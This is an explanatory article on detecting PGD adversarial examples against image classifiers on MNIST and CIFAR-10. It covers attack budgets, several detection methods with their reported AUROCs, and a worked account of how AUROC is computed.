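# Detecting PGD adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10: AUROC, clean accuracy and the attack budget

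## PGD attacks, the two datasets and the task of a detector

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the usual setting, a neural network might label a picture of a cat correctly, then label it "truck" after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, sort the defences into three families. Some retrain the classifier on attacked images, some clean up the image before it reaches the classifier, and others leave both unchanged and add a detector, a separate test that flags suspicious images so that the system can refuse to label them.

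A common way to test a detector is to attack images with projected gradient descent (PGD), often using the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The tester then reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The AUROC depends on how far the attack may change a pixel, how carefully the tester ran the attack, which images it started from, and whether it took the detector into account.

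### What counts as a slight change

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an image x that a classifier correctly assigns to class c. It is an image z that the classifier assigns to a different class, that lies within a distance ε of x, and that contains only legal pixel values.

L-infinity distance, one measure of the distance between two images, is the largest difference at any single pixel value. The L-infinity budget (epsilon, or ε) is therefore the most by which an attack may change any one pixel value, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. It doesn't limit how many values change, so an attack with a budget of 0.03 may change every pixel value in the image by up to 0.03.

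Small budgets are dangerous because the attacker can change every pixel value at once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε. If the image has n values and the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96 times the average weight size, although no value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

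Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full ε in one step, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. The loss, which training minimizes, is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

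### Projected gradient descent

FGSM relies on the gradient at the clean image, and that gradient can be a poor guide to the loss a whole ε away. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues therefore replaced the single leap with several small steps and clipped the result to the same ε, a refinement that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes as superior to FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the many-step method as projected gradient descent, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. They ran it from random starting points and made the case for it as the attack that a defence ought to withstand. It works like this:

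1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to every pixel value of the clean image. This is the random start.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and keep only its sign for each pixel value: plus if raising the value would raise the loss, minus if lowering it would.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip to the budget: if a value now lies more than ε from its clean value, put it back at the limit.
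5. Clip to the valid range: if a value now lies below 0 or above 1, put it at 0 or 1. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the same rule for images on the 0 to 255 scale.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.
7. If the tester can afford it, restart the whole procedure from new random points, and count the attack as successful if any run produces a wrong label.

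Steps 2 to 5 make up the update formula:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, θ is the classifier's weights and L is the loss. Π is the projection, which for an L-infinity budget applies the two clippings to each pixel. The attack is called "descent" although it increases the loss, because Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative of the loss. They use the sign of the gradient so that every pixel value moves by exactly α, whatever the gradient's size, which makes the step size easier to choose.

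This example shows how clipping affects a single pixel. The pixel's clean value is 0.50, the budget is 8/255 (about 0.031) and the step size is 2/255 (about 0.0078). There is no random start, and the gradient's sign stays positive throughout.

| Step | Value before clipping | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.5078 | 0.5078 |
| 2 | 0.5157 | 0.5157 |
| 3 | 0.5235 | 0.5235 |
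| 4 | 0.5314 | 0.5314 |
| 5 | 0.5392 | 0.5314 |

After four steps the pixel has used up its budget, so the fifth step changes nothing. Because the other pixels are changing too, the sign of its gradient may flip at a later step, and its value then moves back down. A pixel with a clean value of 0.99 is limited by the other clipping rule. The budget would allow a value of 1.02, but the valid range ends at 1, which the pixel reaches at the second step.

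With a random start, the pixel may begin at the bottom of its allowed range and need eight steps to reach the top. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of this size during training on CIFAR-10 and twenty for their hardest test.

In adversarial training, the developer trains a classifier to label attacked images correctly, generating new attacks against its current weights as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which PGD searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most and training then adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. This often somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images.

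Their results also show how much the details of the attack matter. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, all at the same budget. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under forty steps with one start and 89.3% under a hundred steps with twenty starts. "PGD at 8/255" therefore refers to a family of attacks, some much weaker than others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, recommends reporting every setting of the attack for this reason.

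To test how well PGD finds the worst allowed change, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack which uses only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein later found cases where PGD falls well short, and they traced the failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to decide which way to change each pixel, so a pixel with a zero gradient stays the same.

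Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. When they divided the model's raw outputs by a constant, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, PGD became far more effective. A tester who runs PGD against such an overconfident classifier may therefore be measuring a detector's performance on images that were altered by little more than the random starting noise and did not fool the classifier.

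Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without any hand-tuning: two PGD variants that adjust the step size automatically, and two attacks of other kinds.

### The two datasets and their budgets

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that LeCun, Cortes and Burges assembled from scans held by the US standards agency NIST (*The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky describes it as a labelled subset of the much larger 80 million tiny images collection.

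| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour |
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Classes | 10 digits | 10 animals and vehicles |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 (1,000 per class) |
| Customary budget, 0 to 1 scale | 0.3 | 8/255, about 0.031 |
| Same budget out of 255 | 76.5 | 8 |
| Test attack of Mądry and colleagues | 40 or 100 steps of 0.01 | 7 or 20 steps of 2/255 |

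The first 5,000 digits in the MNIST test set are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, as LeCun and colleagues warn. NIST collected the first half from Census Bureau employees, while high-school students wrote the second. A tester who saves computing time by attacking only the first 1,000 images, instead of a random 1,000, therefore uses only the easier digits.

The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, which makes sense because each MNIST pixel roughly records ink or no ink. The original scans were pure black and white, and resizing them introduced the grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues call the images "essentially binary". At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise an empty pixel from 0 to 0.3 and lower a fully inked one from 1 to 0.7, and a person can still read the digit. Mądry and colleagues point out that once the budget exceeds 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into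 a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

CIFAR-10 photographs lack the sharp contrast between ink and paper of MNIST digits, and researchers mostly use a budget of 8/255 for them. The public leaderboard RobustBench helped make this budget standard. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) says that the leaderboard's most commonly reported ranking uses AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and argues that this budget is unrealistically strong.

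Comparing budgets across papers takes some care, because authors write them on different scales. Mądry and colleagues write the CIFAR-10 budget simply as 8, out of 255. Yun and colleagues use decimals on the 0 to 1 scale for most of their tests, and multiplying by 255 converts them:

| Budget, 0 to 1 scale | Out of 255 | Use in Yun and colleagues on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2.6 | attack that takes the detector into account |
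| 0.02 | about 5.1 | PGD in the main comparison |
| 0.031 (8/255) | 8 | attacks that take the detector into account |
| 0.05 | about 12.8 | FGSM in the main comparison |

So the changes to the PGD images in the main comparison are about a third smaller than the customary budget of 8/255 allows, while the changes to the FGSM images are larger. A difference in AUROC between the two attacks may therefore reflect their budgets as well as the attacks themselves.

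Some papers use another scale. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1 after preprocessing the images so that the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their ε is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, and multiplying it by 255 would not convert it to pixel levels.

Rounding can also matter when the budget is small. An 8-bit image file stores pixel values in steps of 1/255, so with a budget of 0.01, an attacker who has to save the result as a file can change each value by at most two steps in either direction.

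### What a detector has to do

A detector gives each image a score, and a higher score means the image is more suspicious. Someone chooses a threshold, and the system flags every image that scores above it. The system normally rejects flagged images, which means it withholds the classifier's label and either gives no answer or sends the image to a slower check, such as review by a person.

An image is either attacked or clean, and the system either flags it or accepts it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented examples for 10,000 clean test images and an attacked copy of each.

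| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | true positive: 9,200 | false negative: 800 |
| Clean image | false positive: 500 | true negative: 9,500 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked images that the system flags, here 92%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags, here 5%. When the threshold is lowered, each rate rises or stays the same. An operating point is a chosen threshold together with the TPR and FPR it produces.

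A developer can set the threshold without having seen any attacks. Yun and colleagues score a held-out set of clean images, sort the scores from low to high, and choose the threshold that leaves the desired share of scores above it. For n images and a desired FPR of α (not the PGD step size α), they use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 5,000 images and a desired FPR of 5%, that is the 4,751st score, and 249 clean images lie above it.

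On a fresh set of 5,000 clean images, Yun and colleagues' threshold flagged 279 (5.58%), slightly more than the target of 250 (5%). The threshold works only as long as the clean images in use resemble those in the calibration set. When the images change severely, it can flag far too many, and Yun and colleagues had to recalibrate it on clean images of the new kind.

The table of outcomes does not show all the consequences of rejection. Rejecting an attacked image counts as a successful defence, even though the image goes unlabelled. Rejecting a clean image is a loss, even if the classifier had labelled it correctly. A false negative does no harm if the classifier still gives the right label. An attack therefore does damage only when the same image gets a wrong label and a score at or below the threshold.

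PGD as described so far is a fixed attack, which tries only to make the classifier give a wrong label and ignores the detector. A detector-aware attack, often called adaptive, tries to get both a wrong label and a low detector score. Some papers describe the difference by what the attacker knows. Yun and colleagues use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who has full access to the classifier but does not know about the detector, and "perfect knowledge" for one who knows both.

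The 2019 checklist includes testing against adaptive attacks that have access to the whole defence. But Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) observe in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* that researchers still mostly evaluate detectors on the assumption that the attacker knows nothing about them.

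## How detectors score an image

A detector's score is based on an assumption about how attacked images differ from clean ones. One assumption is that an attacked image lies close to the boundary between two classes. Another is that its features differ from those of clean images. The assumption determines how the score is computed and what the detector needs, such as attacked training images, a stored reference set or an extra model.

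Most detectors compute an image's score from the classifier's internal values. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the image's features at that layer. The final layer produces one raw output per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

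### Predictions before and after simplifying the image

Feature squeezing simplifies the image and measures how far the classifier's prediction moves. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, simplified images by median smoothing, which replaces each pixel value with the median of a 2 × 2 window. Another option is to reduce the number of brightness or colour levels. The score is

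score(x) = ‖ g(x) − g(squeeze(x)) ‖₁

Here g(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. The score is 0 if the prediction stays the same and 2 if all the probability moves to other classes. These invented predictions show how it works:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | |
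| Clean cat, smoothed | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Attacked cat | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | |
| Attacked cat, smoothed | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 1.26 |

Smoothing barely alters what a clean picture shows, so the classifier's prediction should stay about the same. An attack relies on a precise pattern of small pixel changes, and smoothing breaks up that pattern, which can change the prediction. The method needs no extra model and only one more pass through the classifier. Computing the score requires no attacked images, although Xu and colleagues used some to choose the threshold. False alarms come from clean images the classifier is unsure about, because smoothing can change those predictions a lot too.

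Xu and colleagues tested the detector on Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. They say that squeezing is so effective partly because these changes are small. PGD can use its whole budget and keep raising the loss after the label has flipped, so the smoothed image may still get the wrong label, in which case the score stays low. Good results against Carlini and Wagner's attacks therefore don't show how well squeezing works against PGD.

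In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) measure an image's distance to the decision boundary more directly. Their detector attacks every incoming image, counts the steps until the label changes, and treats a low count as suspicious. They reason that training moves clean images away from the boundary, while an attacker who wants a small change tends to stop just beyond it.

On the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the estimated smallest change that would alter the label averaged 0.385 for clean images and 0.033 for images attacked with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. On the first 100 MNIST test images, the averages were 3.56 and 0.026. CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, the one-step method, were much harder to tell from clean ones, with an average of 0.274. Each estimate took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card,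 so the detector counts attack steps instead.

### Distances in the network's features

Other detectors measure how far an image's features lie from those of clean images. Kimin Lee and colleagues did this in 2018 with the Mahalanobis distance, a textbook measure that takes into account how much each feature normally varies. For features z at some layer, the squared distance to class c is

M_c(x) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

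where μ_c is the average feature list of clean images in class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance to the nearest class can serve as the score.

Suppose a class has two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If an image differs from the class average by 0.5 in both, the first feature adds (0.5/1)² = 0.25 to its squared Mahalanobis distance and the second adds (0.5/0.1)² = 25. Euclidean distance would treat the two differences alike. The Mahalanobis distance gives most weight to shifts that clean images rarely show, so an attack that pushes features in such a direction should stand out even if the shift is small.

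Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Xingjun Ma and colleagues applied to detection in 2018, measures the number of dimensions in which an image's neighbours spread out, based on how quickly their number grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius takes in about four times as many points if they lie on a flat sheet and about eight times as many if they fill a solid. The features of clean images tend to lie on a thin surface in feature space. An attack pushes an image off that surface, where its neighbours lie in more directions, so its LID should be higher. The detector computes one LID value per layer and learns from clean and attacked examples how to weight these values.

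Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, compares an image at each layer of the classifier with the most similar images in a stored reference set. If the classifier labels an image a truck but its neighbours are mostly cats, the label has little support and the image is suspicious. Latent neighbourhood graph (LNG), by Ahmed Abusnaina and colleagues, builds a graph linking an image to its neighbours in a stored collection and trains a network to detect adversarial images from that graph.

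These reference sets take up a lot of memory. Yun and colleagues calculate that storing 1,024 features for each of 40,000 images takes 41 million numbers, nearly 24 times the number of parameters in ResNet-110, the network they use on CIFAR-10. Adding a full table of links between the images raises the total to 1.64 billion.

### Neighbourhood consistency

BEYOND, which Zhiyuan He and colleagues published in 2024, creates neighbours for the incoming image by altering copies of it, so it needs no stored images. It passes these copies through a second network trained by self-supervised learning. Such a network learns from unlabelled images, typically by giving similar features to different versions of the same image.

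Altered copies of a clean image should have features close to those of the original. An attacker who targets the classifier chooses pixel changes to fool that network, and these changes may not affect the second network in the same way or survive the alterations. The features of the attacked image and its copies then differ, and the detector uses this difference as the score.

BEYOND needs no attacked images for training, but it needs a good self-supervised model for the kind of image it checks. In Yun and colleagues' comparison, BEYOND added 20.6 million parameters to a classifier with 1.7 million, which makes the detector about twelve times the size of the classifier.

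### Inconsistency between layers

Yun and colleagues look for signs of attack inside the classifier. They made altered copies of clean images, some by attack and others by harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise. They then measured how much the difference between original and copy grew from each layer to the next. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, this growth exceeded its normal range at least once for 87.5% of attacked copies and 3.6% of harmless ones. For attacked copies, the largest increase between layers made up about 70% of the total growth on average.

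A detector in use has no clean original for comparison. Yun and colleagues' recovery testing (RT) gets round this with small recovery networks, trained on clean images only. Each one takes the features at the last layer before the logits, z_L, and tries to reconstruct the features at an earlier layer k. The recovery error at that layer is another feature distance:

e_k(x) = ‖ z_k(x) − R_k(z_L(x)) ‖²

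R_k is the recovery network for layer k, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences. The recovery networks have seen only clean combinations of early and late features. If an attack changes the features at layer k by more than the reconstruction follows, the error rises. The RT score combines the size of the errors with their concentration:

RT(x) = [ log n − H(softmax(e)) ] × log(average of e)

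Here e is the list of errors, n is the number of layers in it, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. When all the errors are equal, H reaches its maximum of log n and the first factor is zero. When one error dominates, H is close to zero and the first factor is large. Two invented images with three recovered layers show the effect:

| | Errors | Average error | First factor | RT score |
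|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Attacked image | 2.0, 6.0, 2.2 | 3.4 | 0.907 | 1.11 |

The attacked image's average error is only 1.7 times as high, but its score is more than a hundred times as high because the error is concentrated in one layer.

RT cannot test the logits, since no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. Logit-layer testing (LT) covers that gap with an idea close to feature squeezing. It applies a few learned transformations to the image and compares the classifier's output before and after. Leaving out small constants that prevent the logarithm of zero, the score is

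LT(x) = average over the transformations of [ log(H(p) × Δoutput) − log(Δfeatures) ]

H(p) is the entropy of the original class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. Δoutput measures how far the probabilities after the transformation are from complete certainty in the original label, and it is at least one half if the transformation flips the label. Δfeatures is the change in the network's internal features. A high score means that the output changed a lot while the internal features changed only modestly, as expected close to a border between classes. Yun and colleagues tune the transformations to keep this score low on clean images.

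The three components of LT depend heavily on each other. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the full score had an AUROC of 98.6%, where 50% is chance. Without the entropy term it fell to 59.4%, and without the feature change to 65.5%. RT depends less on each of its two factors. Its AUROC was 96.9% with both and at least 94% when Yun and colleagues removed either one.

RLT combines the RT and LT scores. To put them on a common scale, it converts an image's percentile among clean images on each score to standard deviations from the average on a bell curve. It then adds the squares of the two values. An image at the 97.7th percentile on RT and the 84.1st on LT is two and one standard deviations above the average, so its RLT score is 2² + 1² = 5. Clean images average about 2. Because the values are squared, an unusually low RT or LT score also makes an image suspicious.

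Fitting RLT requires many clean images but no attacked ones. In one experiment, Yun and colleagues used 40,000 clean images to fit the recovery networks and the transformations, another 5,000 for the percentiles, and a further set for the threshold. RLT adds about 2.6 million parameters, 1.5 times as many as the classifier has. The recovery networks are fitted to one classifier, so a developer who replaces it must train them again.

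### Networks that learn from attacked images

A developer can train a network to tell clean images from attacked ones instead of designing a score by hand. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) describe several versions of this approach in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a separate two-way classifier on the images themselves. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues added an extra "attacked" class to the original classifier and retrained it. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on the classifier's intermediate features.

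In all three cases, the score is the network's estimate of the probability that the image was attacked. Attacked images should score higher because the network is trained to give them higher scores, so the developer needs no theory of how an attack changes an image. But the network may learn any pattern that separates attacked images from clean ones in training, including quirks of the particular attack the developer used.

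Yin and colleagues train on attacks against the detector instead of attacks against the classifier. Their method, also known as GAT (generative adversarial training), uses one detector per class, so ten for MNIST or CIFAR-10. The truck detector, for instance, learns to accept clean trucks and to reject everything else, even after PGD has altered the other images to look as much like trucks to the detector as the budget allows. For class k, training minimises the sum of two averages:

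average over images of other classes of [ max over δ of L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + average over images of class k of L(h_k(x), 1)

Here h_k is the detector, δ is a change within the budget, and L is the loss for missing the target output. The target is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The attack applies only to images from other classes, which is why the title includes the word "asymmetrical".

In use, an attack matters only if it also makes the classifier output k. Yin and colleagues drop this condition during training, which simplifies the search for attacks and gives the attacker more options. The detector's worst case in training is therefore at least as bad as its worst case in use.

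The classifier first labels the image, and the detector for that label then produces a logit. If the logit is low, the system rejects the image. For example, if an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "truck", the picture still has to get past the truck detector, which was trained on altered images from other classes. In another version, the detectors replace the classifier. The system picks the class whose detector gives the highest logit, and rejects the image if that logit is low.

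Yin and colleagues treat clean images as the positives. Their true positive rate is the share of clean images that the system accepts, so a rate of 95% corresponds to an FPR of 5% in the usual terms. Their false positive rate is the share of attacked images that fool the classifier and are also accepted.

Rectified rejection, by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, also builds rejection into training but is much simpler. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label, and an attack can make it high for a wrong label. Pang and colleagues add a small extra output to an adversarially trained classifier and multiply the confidence by it. They train this output so that the product approximates the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. When the classifier chooses the wrong label, that probability is low, so the product should be low too, and the system rejects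 the image.

### The detectors under fixed PGD

Yun and colleagues compared several of these detectors on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 classifier. They used a fixed PGD attack with a budget of 0.02 and 50 steps of 0.002 from a random start. They report results both with and without this attack in the detector's training data.

| Detector | Needs besides the classifier | AUROC, PGD absent from training | AUROC, PGD present in training |
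|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | stored reference set | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| LID | nearest neighbours, attacked images | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| LNG | neighbour graph, attacked images | 63.1% | 91.4% |
| RT | recovery networks fitted on clean images | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| LT | transformations fitted on clean images | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| BEYOND | self-supervised model | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The combined RLT score came first or second under PGD. Three other detectors in the main comparison scored between 55% and 83%. In a separate comparison of two kinds of PGD, RLT reached 99.5% with the L-infinity version. These figures don't exactly match the table, where LT alone scored two points higher.

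DkNN ranked attacked images above clean ones about as often as chance would, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. LID did only slightly better when it had not been trained on PGD examples. An image's neighbours in the classifier's feature space therefore did little to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. This may be because PGD, in pushing an image towards the wrong class, also moves its features close to those of that class's clean images, so its neighbours support the wrong label.

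BEYOND compares images in a network that the attack did not target, and RT compares layers with each other. Both did far better. The team that developed RT and LT reported these figures and had an interest in its own methods, but BEYOND still beat both RT alone and LT alone.

### Attacks that were missing from training

LNG's AUROC was 91% when its training data included PGD and 63% when they didn't. Measured from the 50% of a coin toss, LNG lost about two-thirds of its advantage. The classifier, the test attack and the budget all stayed the same, so the difference comes from what the detector had seen. How much it mattered depended on the attack:

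| Test attack | Budget | LNG, attack absent from training | LNG, attack present in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Square | 8/255 | 94.7% | 98.8% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 63.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 58.5% | 84.0% |

The Square attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. When trained on other attacks, LNG detected Square and FGSM well but failed on PGD and on AutoAttack, which includes two variants of PGD.

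Carlini and Wagner's attack appears only in the results for attacks included in training, which suggests that LNG was trained on it for the tests on attacks left out of training. If so, LNG learned from an attack that searches for small changes and was then tested on one that simply raises the loss as far as it can.

LID shows a similar gap, and the gap is wider on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. There, its AUROC under PGD was 53% when the detector was trained without PGD examples and 98% when it was trained with them, so the second figure alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

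For a detector trained on attacked images, the higher figure applies when the defender has correctly guessed which attack will be used. Real attackers choose their own method and can avoid the well-known ones, so the lower figure is a better guide to how well the detector would work against an unfamiliar attack. A report that gives only one AUROC should state which attacks the developer used in training. Training on more attacks helps against those attacks and perhaps similar ones, but the developer still has to test on attacks that were left out.

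BEYOND, RT and LT have the same value in both columns because they are fitted without attacked images. They therefore can't overfit to one attack, but they may still detect some attacks poorly. RT's AUROC was above 99.9% under AutoAttack but 85.4% under Square.

The settings of such a detector can also depend on attacked images. RT and LT each use the layers from a chosen depth onwards. When Yun and colleagues forced both to start at the same depth, RLT's AUROC under PGD was 1.3 to 3.6 points lower than with the best separate choices. A developer who picks the depths by comparing AUROC values needs attacked images, and the choice will favour detecting the attacks used in that comparison.

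### Moving a detector to another classifier

Many of these detectors use the features of one particular classifier. Replacing that classifier changes the features and what they represent. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) studied whether a detector can still work after such a change.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector takes features from four stages of the classifier and condenses each set into a list of 128 numbers. It treats the four lists as nodes in a graph, with stronger links between similar lists, and a small network turns the graph into a probability that the image is attacked. They train the detector on clean images and PGD-attacked copies.

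When the detector is moved to a new classifier, the part that judges the graph stays the same and only the part that condenses the classifier's features is retrained. Another small network compares each new feature list with the one the old classifier produces for the same image, and makes a limited correction towards the detector's expected input.

They tried three moves: from ResNet18 to ResNet34, the reverse, and from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, a network of a different design. These are the average AUROCs on CIFAR-10, where 1% of the training data is about 420 images:

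| Share of training data used for the new classifier | Moved with GraphRectify | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.6% | 86.7% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| 100% | 93.2% | 88.8% |

Without adaptation, the old detector had an AUROC of 33.6% on the new classifiers, below the 50% expected from guessing. It usually gave clean images higher scores than attacked ones. With 1% of the data, a new detector beat the adapted one, but with 5% or more, the adapted detector did better by two to four points.

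The moved detector's lead may come partly from the short training. Both detectors trained for five rounds of at most 20 batches of 128 images, so neither processed more than 12,800 clean images, however many were available. A new detector might catch up with longer training. Using the moved detector also requires running the old classifier alongside the new one on every image, which adds computation.

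These percentages aren't comparable with those for fixed PGD at 0.02, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far averaged over four detector-aware attacks at 8/255.

### Tests on batches of images

Some statistical methods examine a batch of images together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch could plausibly have come from the same source as a reference set of clean images. A positive result means that the batch as a whole looks unusual, but it doesn't identify the attacked images, so the system cannot tell which labels to withhold.

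USAD compares the batch with the reference set, using features from the classifier's next-to-last layer. It measures how widely the features spread in each set. It also adds random noise to each image several times and measures how much the features vary. Attacked images should differ from clean ones on both measures, because an attack moves them away from the usual region of clean images and leaves them close to a class border. USAD combines the two differences into one number.

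To set the threshold, USAD mixes the batch with the reference images, splits the mixture at random many times and measures the difference between the two parts of each split. It raises an alarm if the difference between the original batch and the reference images exceeds 95% of these values. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5% for batches of clean images from the same source as the reference set. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also set off the alarm, because the test detects any difference of the kind it measures.

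Zhou and colleagues measure USAD by its power, the share of attacked batches that raise an alarm. On CIFAR-10 with PGD at 4/255, its power was 100% with batches of ten images, all attacked. An older method of the same type reached 29%. In batches of 50, USAD's power was 90% when 60% of the images were clean and 35% when 80% were clean.

A test on a batch of images can have a power of 100% even if its score is a weak detector for single images. Suppose the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for clean images and 1 for attacked ones. A random attacked image then scores higher than a random clean one 76% of the time, and a threshold with an FPR of 5% catches only 26% of attacked images. But the average score of 50 images has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a test on that average would detect a fully attacked batch almost every time.

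The 5% false alarm rate also counts images for a per-image detector but batches for a batch test. A per-image detector wrongly flags 500 of every 10,000 clean images. With batches of 50, a batch test wrongly flags about 10 of every 200 clean batches, and if the system holds back every image in a flagged batch, it again delays about 500 images. Zhou and colleagues regard the two kinds of method as complementary and suggest using the batch test to monitor traffic, with an alarm triggering other defences or a check by a person.

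## How AUROC is computed and what it leaves out

Most of the percentages in the comparisons above are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which many papers call AUC. AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds. A detector in use has only one threshold, and it can miss many attacks at that threshold even if its AUROC is near 1.

### From scores to a curve

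Suppose a tester scores four clean images and four attacked ones, with these invented results:

- Clean: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6
- Attacked: 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9

The ROC curve shows the TPR and FPR at every possible threshold for these scores. The tester starts with a threshold so high that the system flags nothing, then lowers it past one image's score at a time. Each attacked image flagged this way raises the TPR by 0.25, and each clean image raises the FPR by the same amount.

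| Threshold just below | Newly flagged image | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (above all scores) | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | attacked | 25% | 0% |
| 0.7 | attacked | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | clean | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | attacked | 75% | 25% |
| 0.4 | attacked | 100% | 25% |
| 0.3 | clean | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | clean | 100% | 75% |
| 0.1 | clean | 100% | 100% |

With the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis, these points form a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect detector's curve rises to a TPR of 100% before it moves right. Random scores produce a curve near the diagonal, with an area of about one half under it.

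Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, write the area as an integral:

AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR)

When the ROC curve is a staircase, the area under it is a sum of rectangles. In the example, the curve has a height of 0.5 up to an FPR of 0.25 and a height of 1 after that, so the area is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

### Counting pairs

The tester can get the same AUROC without drawing a curve, by comparing every attacked image with every clean one. The attacked images at 0.4 and 0.5 each outscore three clean images, and those at 0.7 and 0.9 each outscore all four. The attacked image therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives 0.875.

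The two methods agree because each clean image adds one strip to the area under the curve. The height of the strip is the share of attacked images that outscore that clean image, which is 50% for the clean image at 0.6 and 100% for the other three. The area is the average of these heights, and this average is also the share of pairs that the attacked images win. Including ties, the formula is

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (attacked images × clean images)

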